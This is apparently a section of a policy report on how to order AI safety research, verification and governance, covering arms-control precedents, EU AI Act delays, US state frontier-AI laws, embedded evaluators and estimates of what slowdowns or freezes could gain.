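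The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The convention established that biological weapons were unacceptable, but it could not stop or expose a powerful member determined to cheat.

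Six agreements are too few to establish a rule, and they are a biased sample. Countries that fail to agree usually leave no treaty to study, and some may have failed because they lacked a way to check compliance. Other factors also changed at the same time as verification. By 1988, Soviet leaders were much more willing to let foreign inspectors in, which may explain the INF Treaty and the joint test measurements better than any new instrument does.

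Nuclear weapons are also easier to monitor than AI models. Inspectors can count missiles, and a nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of miles away. A trained AI model is a file, and copying it leaves little for outsiders to detect. Computing power also has far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, which makes AI more like biology. But chips are physical and come from a few factories, so countries can count them more easily than bacteria. Hashes also have no close equivalent in biology, where a laboratory cannot commit to a complete record of its work and later prove that the record is unchanged.

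### Which limits can come first?

Countries can agree on a limit before verification is mature if their existing tools would reveal a serious violation, or if nobody would gain much by cheating. A government would gain little by cheating on an agreement to share information about accidents. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents. A government that hid an accident would make the channel less useful, but it would not get a stronger model.

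Several stricter limits meet the first condition. Countries could stop building data centers above about 10 megawatts, register new chips, or shut down known sites, and check compliance mainly through satellites, sales records and inspectors. These measures would make a large secret project harder to supply and conceal, though they would not rule out a hidden site. That may be enough if the agreement is short and the hidden site would have to catch up with much larger ones.

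A government can verify compliance more easily among its own companies because it doesn't have to negotiate with a rival state. It can require them to open their records, protect employees who report violations, and punish executives who lie. It can therefore impose waiting periods and caps on research computing domestically before engineers have perfected any verification device.

Limits that leave chips running need better checks to hold between rivals. One such limit is a cap on training while data centers keep serving customers. A cap as low as MIRI's especially needs better checks, because a site too small for satellites to recognize could break it within a month. Countries could sign such an agreement early, but they would have to turn off whatever they could not check. Rules about which algorithms researchers may study, or what a model in a weapon may decide, are even harder to verify,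 because switching off data centers would not reveal a violation. Without better verification, such rules would be much like the Biological Weapons Convention, which is useful as a statement of what is unacceptable but dangerous to rely on.

The main objection to agreeing limits before verification is ready is that leaders may reject a deal that idles many expensive chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable checks on chip activity to increase political support because permitted work could continue. That is a good reason to fund verification research now, but a weaker reason to delay every limit until the research is finished, since a government frightened enough to accept a shutdown would not need most of that research.

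Negotiators could also make the unfinished verification work part of the agreement. Each data center would stay off, or run only part of its equipment, until engineers from both countries had tested the checks there. Operators would then have a strong commercial reason to help, though they would also press inspectors to approve weak checks. The two governments should begin joint tests as soon as they sign, so that better measurements do not have to wait for ratification as they did in 1974.

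## Must regulators and standards be ready before rules bind?

A government can make rules for its own companies without negotiating with them first, but the companies need to know what a rule requires, and officials need the staff and skill to check whether they have complied. The European Union's AI Act set deadlines for both this preparation and the rules. The preparation fell behind, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of the rules.

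### The EU's missing standards

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A system can be high-risk without being advanced. A simple program that ranks job applicants could qualify, because a bad ranking can keep someone from being hired.

The program's maker has to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not define. European standards bodies, led by CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to turn these requirements into technical instructions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, explained in 2024 that if a company follows an official standard, its system is legally presumed to comply. A company can also comply without a standard, but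 it then has to make its own case, which the authorities may reject.

The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, which would have given companies about 15 months to apply them, but the standards bodies missed that date. National governments were also late in setting up their regulators and the system for approving products. Each delay made the other worse. For example, the maker of a face-recognition system can often assess its own product if it follows official standards. Without standards, it needs approval from an outside body, and governments had to authorize those bodies first.

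In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the digital omnibus on AI, European Union legislators blamed these delays for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The regulation took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The table compares the original timetable, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, with the amended one.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
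|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2, 2025 | Same, with new bans from December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Same |
| Fines for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Same |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

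In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission refused, then proposed its own delay that November. Supporters of a delay argued that companies should not have to guess what the standards would require. The preamble adds that experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the rest.

Digital-rights groups opposed the change. People whom a program wrongly rejects for a job or a loan will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, and some may wait much longer because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their makers significantly change the design. A hiring program first sold in autumn 2027 could therefore fall outside rules that would have covered it under the original timetable. The delay also penalizes companies that spent money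 to be ready on time.

The case for delay is strongest for small companies, which can't easily pay lawyers to interpret a word like "appropriate". It doesn't justify delaying every rule until it has a standard, and EU legislators didn't think it did. The omnibus itself bans AI systems intended to generate non-consensual intimate images, and systems that foreseeably generate them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That phrase is about as vague as "appropriate", but the ban applies less than five months after publication. Legislators accepted the uncertainty where the harm was obvious and the rule was narrow.

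They also kept the dates for general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the debate over advanced AI. Those rules had no official standards either, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Companies can use the code to show compliance until standards are ready, and they had a year to adjust before they could be fined. A stopgap like this is easier to arrange for a handful of large developers than for the thousands of companies that make or use high-risk systems.

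### A gate or a date?

Under the Commission's original proposal, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable guidance were available, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The rules for AI in products would have started 12 months after that confirmation. The latest possible dates were December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Leaseurope reports that the final text made these the actual start dates.

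Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed the standards on January 2, 2027, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied from July 2, five months earlier than they now will. But companies supply many of the experts who draft standards, and a company that disliked the rules would have had a reason to work slowly. A fixed date removes that incentive and lets everyone plan, though the standards could be late again in December 2027, and the EU would then face the same choice.

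### What disclosure gives an auditor

Three US states have avoided much of this problem by asking companies to write down their own safety methods. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, but independent audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028. All three laws focus on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models.

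The laws are otherwise very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026). A company has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on its models. It also has to send state officials its risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A company can meet these requirements before there is an agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

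Each document makes a later audit easier. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for bioweapons skills before employees use it. The report on each model summarizes the company's assessment of that model's risks. An auditor can ask for the test records and compare their dates with the date employees first used the model. An auditor can also use any incident report to decide where to look more closely. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that when Illinois companies redact what they publish, they must keep the full version for five years.

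The order works only because the states' laws complement one another. In Illinois, the duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin on January 1, 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Because of California's law, the first auditors will have two years of published frameworks to compare. If no other state had acted, they might have had to examine frameworks that companies had only just written.

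The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a government-technology supplier. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Cooley (2026) suggests that having outsiders verify what companies disclose could be the next phase of AI regulation.

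But the audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, which let the company choose most of its own methods. If a company commits in its framework to testing every six months, the auditor can report a skipped test but can't fail the company for not testing monthly, even if that would have been safer. The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

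Illinois's governor signed the law on July 7, 2026, almost 18 months before the audits start. Few people today know how to audit a frontier developer, but accounting and consulting firms now know when they can expect customers, which gives them a reason to train auditors. A deadline can create capacity when someone can sell the missing service. It helped less with the EU's standards, which large committees had to agree on.

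### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, could start checking before the first audits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses it, and talk directly to staff. An evaluator with that access at OpenAI might have noticed the warning signs that one team saw about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

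Outside evaluators had already tried a shorter version. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR followed in October. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

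Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It did so in November, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than an unexplained gap because readers know roughly how much is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgment.

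Embedded evaluators see much the same things as the bank supervisors Amodei compared them to, but they have very different powers.

| | Bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic | Illinois auditor from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company cooperates | The law requires it | Anthropic chose to | The law requires an audit |
| What the public sees | Very little, since most findings are confidential | METR's report, minus redactions | A summary and a redacted report |
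| What happens if the company ignores a problem | The agency can order changes or impose fines | METR can publish its criticism | The attorney general can seek a penalty |

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this difference is decisive. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs them with the threat of large fines. Karpf says monitoring without that force "doesn't work". That may be too strong, since a company can fix a problem just because someone competent pointed it out. But Karpf is right about the most important case, where the fix would cost the company a great deal.

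An agency with legal power also needs leaders who are prepared to use it against an important company. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

### A one-page accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, gave outside evaluation some political support across the industry. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page document calls for companies to have four layers of checks, with roles for outside evaluators and independent oversight boards. President Trump described it as "morally binding".

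The signatories and officials disagree about what comes next. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. That would first require writing most of the law, because a one-page document can establish that companies should have evaluators but has little room to specify which records evaluators may see or whom they should tell about dangerous findings.

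Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for either. It is learning what works by trying it. A future regulator could find this useful, but would then be starting from arrangements the company designed. In the outline for legislation described earlier, Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Accenture already has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, the company it will evaluate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist.

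Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. Accenture probably meets the second criterion in a narrow sense. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. But the managers running the project could lose an important client if they offended Anthropic, and Accenture would have to explain any harsh findings to the customers it has advised to use Claude.

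Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Karpf also expects the pay gap between evaluators and AI lab employees to cause problems. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic can pay around $400,000, so evaluators who earn much less may eventually apply for one and might hesitate to criticize a potential employer.

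METR has less of a commercial interest, but Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

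METR published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report the month after Gyges wrote, which is some evidence against the worry that METR will go easy on Anthropic. The objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a bad review. That would hurt its reputation, but the harm may seem small compared with delaying a profitable model.

A company can pay for its own supervision without controlling it. US national banks pay the fees that fund their federal supervisor, but they can't dismiss an examiner who finds fault. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the evaluators and decide how long they stay. Embedded evaluators could then reasonably replace some of an agency's staff, but they would still need an agency, or at least an attorney general, to act on what they found.

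### Should governments build capacity before choosing rules?

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI think governments should prepare to regulate AI before they know what the rules should be. They assume that AI might transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. They also expect some regulation to become necessary, and point out that competent institutions take a long time to build. Governments that start only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response.

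Strict rules now might stifle useful work or target the wrong dangers. Winter and Bullock would therefore start with reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, secure ways for governments to share information, and staff who can test models before release. They would also develop security standards for model weights, which would be voluntary at first. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and companies very little.

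They also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions quickly. Illinois's law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, in two years a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. An agency with the power to adjust the threshold could respond in months, without waiting for the legislature to pass another law.

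This plan doesn't fully put capacity before rules, because a duty to report is itself a rule that someone has to enforce. Winter and Bullock are closer to the states' approach, in which companies must supply information before governments tell them how to behave. The burden may also be larger than they expect if governments require testing, particularly when testers are scarce and a release has to wait for them.

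The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, shows what an agency can achieve without binding rules. By the spring of 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST, the agency that houses it. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so it could see what the models could do. But Claims Journal (2026) reported in May that no law had established CAISI, and that a director had been forced out days after starting. A future administration could close or ignore it. Legislators could protect its expertise by giving the center permanent duties, even modest ones.

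Another drawback of capacity without public rules is that outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same test to every company, even if officials become very good at testing models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the White House's framework for evaluating frontier models would keep secret both its criteria and the companies it covered.

### Learning by enforcing

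An agency can also learn by using laws that already exist. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm. It gained some experience in December 2023, when it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the company's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The commission relied on its general powers to protect consumers and needed no special AI law or technical standard.

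Officials learn from cases like this what evidence a court will accept and how companies respond when their interests are at stake, which they would be unlikely to learn from a planning exercise. Enforcement also reveals bad definitions, because companies' lawyers will look for them. But the Rite Aid case came after years of harm to shoppers. To learn to prevent a catastrophe, an agency has to practice on lesser violations, such as a late incident report or a test that a company promised and never ran, rather than wait for the catastrophe and then sue the company responsible.

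The states' laws give officials plenty to practice on, but they leave companies to write most of the promises. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a company that materially changes its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Officials could therefore see a company weaken its promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general commitment to pause, but have no power to stop it. Legislators could set a minimum based on the best published frameworks, but if they announced that plan too early, companies might promise less to keep the minimum low.

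A law can also include a fallback in case its standards are late. The AI Act lets the Commission write temporary technical specifications in some cases where the standards bodies fail to deliver, and following them gives the same legal presumption of compliance as following a standard. If the Commission starts drafting these specifications well before December 2027, the EU will have an alternative to postponing the high-risk rules a second time.

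## What waiting costs and what overlap risks

When the EU's technical standards fell behind schedule, legislators chose to wait for them rather than apply the high-risk rules on time and let companies redo some compliance work later. Engineers often face the same choice when one task depends on another, and management researchers have studied when each option works better.

### When does an early start pay?

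Suppose a company needs a steel mold to make a plastic part it is still designing. If toolmakers wait for the final design, they cut the mold only once, but the product comes out later. If they start from a draft, they might save months, or they might have to remake the mold because the designers changed the part. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* uses a similar example to explain a framework from *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997).

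In that framework, overlap helps most when the earlier task's results settle quickly and the later task takes little work to revise. If the results settle slowly but revision takes little work, the later team can work from drafts and update its work as they change. If the results settle quickly but revision takes a lot of work, the earlier team should commit to its results early and not change them afterwards. If the results settle slowly and revision takes a lot of work, managers should look for a part of the later task that depends only on settled results, start on that, and delay the rest.

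The table applies this to the phases of AI oversight.

| Earlier and later work | Do the earlier results settle quickly? | Is the later work cheap to revise? | Sensible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety foundations, then system verification | No, since new models bring new problems | Usually, since most tests are software | Start early and keep revising |
| Safety foundations, then observability | No, since developers keep changing how models work | Monitors are, but a trained model is not | Start early, and decide what a model must reveal before training it |
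| Safety foundations, then compliance verification | This matters little, since inspectors can count chips without knowing how to align a model | Software is, but chips are not | Start now |
| Observability, then reporting rules | Fairly quickly for simple facts, such as whether a break-in happened | Yes, if an agency can amend the rules | Start early |
| Compliance verification, then treaty limits | No, for checks on what a running data center computes | No, since every member has to agree to a change | Begin with limits that inspectors can already check |

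Chips with built-in verification features are the strongest case for waiting. If engineers find a flaw after factories have made a million of these chips, they may not be able to fix it with software. They can still start the design early, as long as nobody orders the million chips until other engineers have tried to defeat the verification features on a few hundred.

Krishnan and colleagues warn that badly managed overlap can raise costs and make the product worse. For AI, a worse product is the more serious danger, because managers can see the cost of rework in their budgets, but a rushed safety test might have a fault that nobody notices until a dangerous model passes it.

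### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that safety work takes 24 months, verification 18 and governance 12. In strict order, the three phases take 54 months.

With overlap, engineers start on verification at month 12, using unfinished safety results. Those results have a 50% chance of changing enough to require 9 months of rework. Legislators start on governance at month 24. Safety is then complete at month 24, governance at month 36, and verification at month 30, or month 39 with rework, so everything is ready at month 36 or 39. On average, overlap saves 16.5 months and adds 4.5 months of rework.

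If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% in each month until all three phases are complete, the total risk over n months is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The risk is about 24% if the phases run in strict order. If they overlap, it is 16.5% without rework and 18% with it, or about 17% on average.

The monthly risk would probably rise as AI became more capable, so the extra months under strict order would be the most dangerous. If the risk started at 0.2% and rose by 0.02 percentage points each month, the total risk would be about 33% under strict order and 19% with overlap.

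The example is too pessimistic in treating unfinished work as useless, since a finished training method would reduce the danger even without a regulator. Counting such partial protection would lower both totals. Overlap would still have the lower total, because no phase finishes later than it would in strict order.

But the example also assumes that overlapped work is as good as sequential work. With the risk constant at 0.5%, overlap would lose its whole advantage if haste left a hidden flaw with about an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe later. People who favor strict order because they distrust rushed safety work could reasonably believe that haste would leave a flaw that bad.

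### What a freeze changes

Strict sequencing looks much safer if governments freeze capability first, as ControlAI and MIRI want. Suppose a freeze cut the monthly risk from 0.5% to 0.02% but had a 1% chance each month of collapsing, which would return the risk to 0.5%.

| What happens to capability | Total risk in strict order | Total risk with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps advancing | 24% | 17% |
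| Governments freeze it, but the freeze may collapse | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| Governments freeze it, and the freeze holds | 1.1% | 0.7% |

In this example, the freeze matters much more than the order of the phases. Strict order under an unreliable freeze is less than half as risky as overlap without a freeze. If the freeze is sure to hold, overlap reduces the risk by less than half a percentage point, and hidden flaws could easily outweigh that.

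Two drawbacks of strict order remain. First, people wait an average of 16.5 months longer for the benefits of stronger AI, such as new medicines. They could keep using existing models in the meantime, but the delay could still be terrible for someone with an illness that a stronger model might help cure.

Strict sequencing also requires a longer freeze. If the risk of collapse is 1% a month, the freeze has a 42% chance of collapsing within 54 months, compared with about 31% under overlap. A collapse might also leave the world in more danger than before. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades it and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. If the monthly risk after a collapse were 1% instead of 0.5%, the totals in the middle row would be about 11% and 6%, still well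 below the risk of letting capability advance throughout.

The most important assumption is therefore that governments can keep a freeze going. Carlsmith thinks the hard questions about restraint are whether it is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation, "though still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". A freeze could also last too long, or development could resume from a worse position when it ends, as Leicht fears.

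A freeze also needs some laws and inspectors from its first day, so even a plan that is strict about capability has to overlap its construction phases a little.

### Vaccines made before the trials ended

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, is a well-documented case of successful overlap. A vaccine can take 10 years or longer to develop, according to the Government Accountability Office report *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). The government announced the program on May 15, 2020, and Americans received the first authorized doses on December 14.

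Vaccine companies normally finish one stage of human trials and study the results before starting the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that during the pandemic, every company that reached the large final trials began them before completing its earliest ones. One company took three weeks for a data review that might normally have taken it six months. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. Some relied on results from earlier vaccines that used the same technology. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running.

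The companies still kept some of the usual order. All six collected early data on safety and antibodies from a small number of people before giving a vaccine to thousands. The two vaccines that regulators authorized that December were about 95% effective in trials.

Under the framework, the early manufacturing worked because the company could throw away the doses if a vaccine failed its trial, and the loss would be mainly financial. The US health department's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* makes the same point, describing the approach as increasing the financial risk "but not the product risk". By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion. Waiting was also extremely harmful. By early February 2021 the United States had recorded about 449,000 COVID-19 deaths, an average of more than 35,000 a month over the previous year.

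HHS's claim was slightly too strong, because the shorter schedule left less time to watch for rare side effects. Regulators authorized the two vaccines once half of the trial participants had at least two months of follow-up, whereas a full license typically requires at least six. Most side effects appear within six weeks, so regulators had a good reason to accept the shorter period in an emergency. One company also skipped the search for the smallest effective dose, accepting that it might give people more than they needed.

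Some of the money was wasted. The House Oversight Committee (2022) reported that nearly 400 million doses had to be destroyed because of failures at one manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions. These were quality control failures, which might also have happened on a slower schedule.

Warp Speed supports building safeguards in parallel. A government that drafts an AI law or trains inspectors too early may waste the money, as it would by paying for doses of a vaccine that fails. Warp Speed is weaker support for using an AI model before safety work on it is complete, which is closer to injecting people before the early safety data are in. None of the six companies did that on a large scale. Even internal use can expose outsiders to the risk, as Hugging Face discovered.

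### Fighter jets built before the tests ended

The F-35 fighter shows the financial risk of overlap when later work is expensive to revise. The US Defense Department started the program in 2001 and planned to develop, test and build the aircraft at the same time. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013) found that the department had invested about $28 billion in 121 aircraft by 2012, when pilots had completed only 22% of the planned flight-test points.

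Testing kept revealing faults in aircraft that had already been built. The program expected to spend about $900 million fixing aircraft from the first four yearly contracts. That came to $15.5 million for each of 58 American aircraft, or roughly 8% of the average contract cost per aircraft. It expected to spend another $827 million on aircraft from the next six contracts. The repair cost per aircraft was falling, as the framework predicts, because fewer changes remained as the design settled.

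The department could have reduced this cost by building fewer aircraft at first. In 2009 GAO warned that the department might buy 360 aircraft for about $57 billion before flight testing ended. By 2013 the department had cut that number to 289 but still expected to pay $57.8 billion for them.

The rework was projected to cost only about $1.7 billion, in a program then expected to cost nearly $400 billion. Failing to make another change in time is expected to cost more than 20 times as much as the rework. In 2008 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, discovered that the cooling system would need more air from the engine than expected. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), Lockheed asked for a redesign in 2013, but officials decided it was too late because the engine's design and verification were complete. The engines therefore wear out faster, which has added $38 billion to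 the estimated cost over the life of the fleet.

Strict order might not have prevented this mistake. The engine met its original requirements, but those requirements were wrong, so engineers could have completed the engine phase, passed every test and discovered the problem only when they assembled the aircraft. An early, rough version of the whole system can reveal this kind of fault while it is still easy to fix, which is an argument for some overlap. In AI, a government might try out a regulator, an auditor and a monitoring log together on one data center before it finished designing any of them.

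By 2024 the F-35 program was more than a decade late and had cost $209 billion more than planned. GAO had traced much of the early trouble to overlap and to decisions made without enough knowledge of the product. There is no good way to estimate how much of the extra cost came from overlap.

The F-35 also shows how overlap can put pressure on a gate. In 2023 the military refused to accept new aircraft until an upgraded computer system was working. Lockheed kept building them and parked them at its facilities, where it risked running out of space. Officials then planned to accept the aircraft with early software that provided none of the new capabilities, and to add those in 2025. The parking problem may not have been the reason, but it is hard to enforce a gate when expensive finished products are waiting for approval. An AI regulator would face similar pressure from a company with a finished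 model or a data center full of idle chips.

### How much time could slower development buy?

AI has no production record like the F-35's, so estimates of what a slowdown would gain come from models. The figures in the table come from the AI Futures Project or from others using its model, so they aren't independent of one another. The last column compares each delay with the work it might allow.

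| Measure | Estimated delay | What might fit into that time |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | A few repeated tests |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | An outside test of one model |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones | An audit, or a prototype of a simple check |
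| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year until rapid self-improvement | The 12-month governance phase in the example, but not the 18-month verification phase |

Lifland gives the first three estimates, and Larsen and Dean the fourth. For the waiting periods, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays would be shorter if companies could exempt small improvements. Each figure is the middle of a wide range.

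Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are longer than the wait itself because the rule applies again to each new AI model. They are still short because researchers can meanwhile use older models that are only slightly behind.

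A computing cap has an immediate effect because it takes away computing power researchers are already using. Waiting periods matter more in the long term. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps but would ideally use both.

The estimate for the cap can be checked against how research speed depends on computing power. By one estimate, a company with a tenth of the computing power for research would take about six times as long (likely range 3.5 to 8) to get through the period of rapid self-improvement. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a company that reduced the share of its computing power used for research from 64% to 15% would work at about a third of its former speed. Six months of progress would then take about 18 months, a gain of about a year. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but it depends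 on the assumption of six months, and nobody knows the true figure.

Governments could also slow the growth of computing power instead of capping its use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks AI can complete, which has been growing exponentially. If computing power grew at half its usual rate, so would the length of those tasks. A doubling that used to take four months would take eight, so a safety phase could last twice as long before AI reached a given level. But the model assumes AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, which is what many supporters of pacing fear most.

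These delays add to whatever time is left without them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters changed their predictions after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. The forecasts moved by roughly a year in three months, about as much time as the cap is supposed to gain, so a plan that works only if the forecast is right to within a year is fragile.

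Suppose the work in the example started in January 2027 and the cap delayed AI's replacement of human researchers from the end of that year to the end of 2028. By then, safety work would just be finishing, and verification would need at least six more months. All the work would be finished in early 2030 if the phases overlapped, or in mid-2031 if they ran in strict order. Both dates are too late, so a cap alone would not be enough even if governments overlapped the phases. An international agreement like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which lasts until 2040, would leave room for the full 54 months of the strict sequence and for long delays.

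### How long is the American lead?

Without an international agreement, the time available for a US slowdown depends on how far behind China is. Estimates of the US lead differ partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How far China is behind today | The emergency plan described earlier | About 6 months, or 8–10 months for models like Anthropic's Mythos |
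| How long China would need to catch up if the US stopped | Scher and colleagues | About 6 months |
| The same | Lifland and colleagues | About a year |
| The same | The emergency plan | 10–14 months |
| The US advantage in computing power | Parrack | 9 to 1, a "multiyear lead" |

The emergency plan's figure is higher for a halt because China would have no new American models to copy. If the US stopped completely, these estimates would leave 6 to 14 months for all the phases together. That is enough time for a first audit or a short law, but the overlapped schedule in the example takes about three times as long.

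Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because pacing does not have to mean stopping. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American company could therefore use less than a third of its computing power for research and still match the Chinese company, even if the Chinese company used all of its own for research. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers.

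These figures allow an estimate of how long the US lead would last under the 15% cap. An American company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would have about 18% less computing power for research than a Chinese company that stayed at 64%. On Parrack's figures, it would work at about 90% of the Chinese company's speed. A lead that would disappear six months after a halt would then last about five years, longer than all three phases would take in strict order. But if three equally large Chinese companies pooled their computing power, the same lead would last only about a year. The estimate leaves out new chips, better algorithms and theft.

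Theft could erase the US lead at any time. Parrack calls that lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or research methods, or train its own models on the outputs of American ones. Security work therefore belongs at the start of any slowdown, because the other phases have only as long as the lead lasts.

Parrack also thinks that pacing might not slow companies much overall, because accidents slow them down too. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. Some of that time might have been lost even with pacing, and a careful company can still have accidents, so this is a reason to expect less delay from pacing than there appears to be, but not to expect none.

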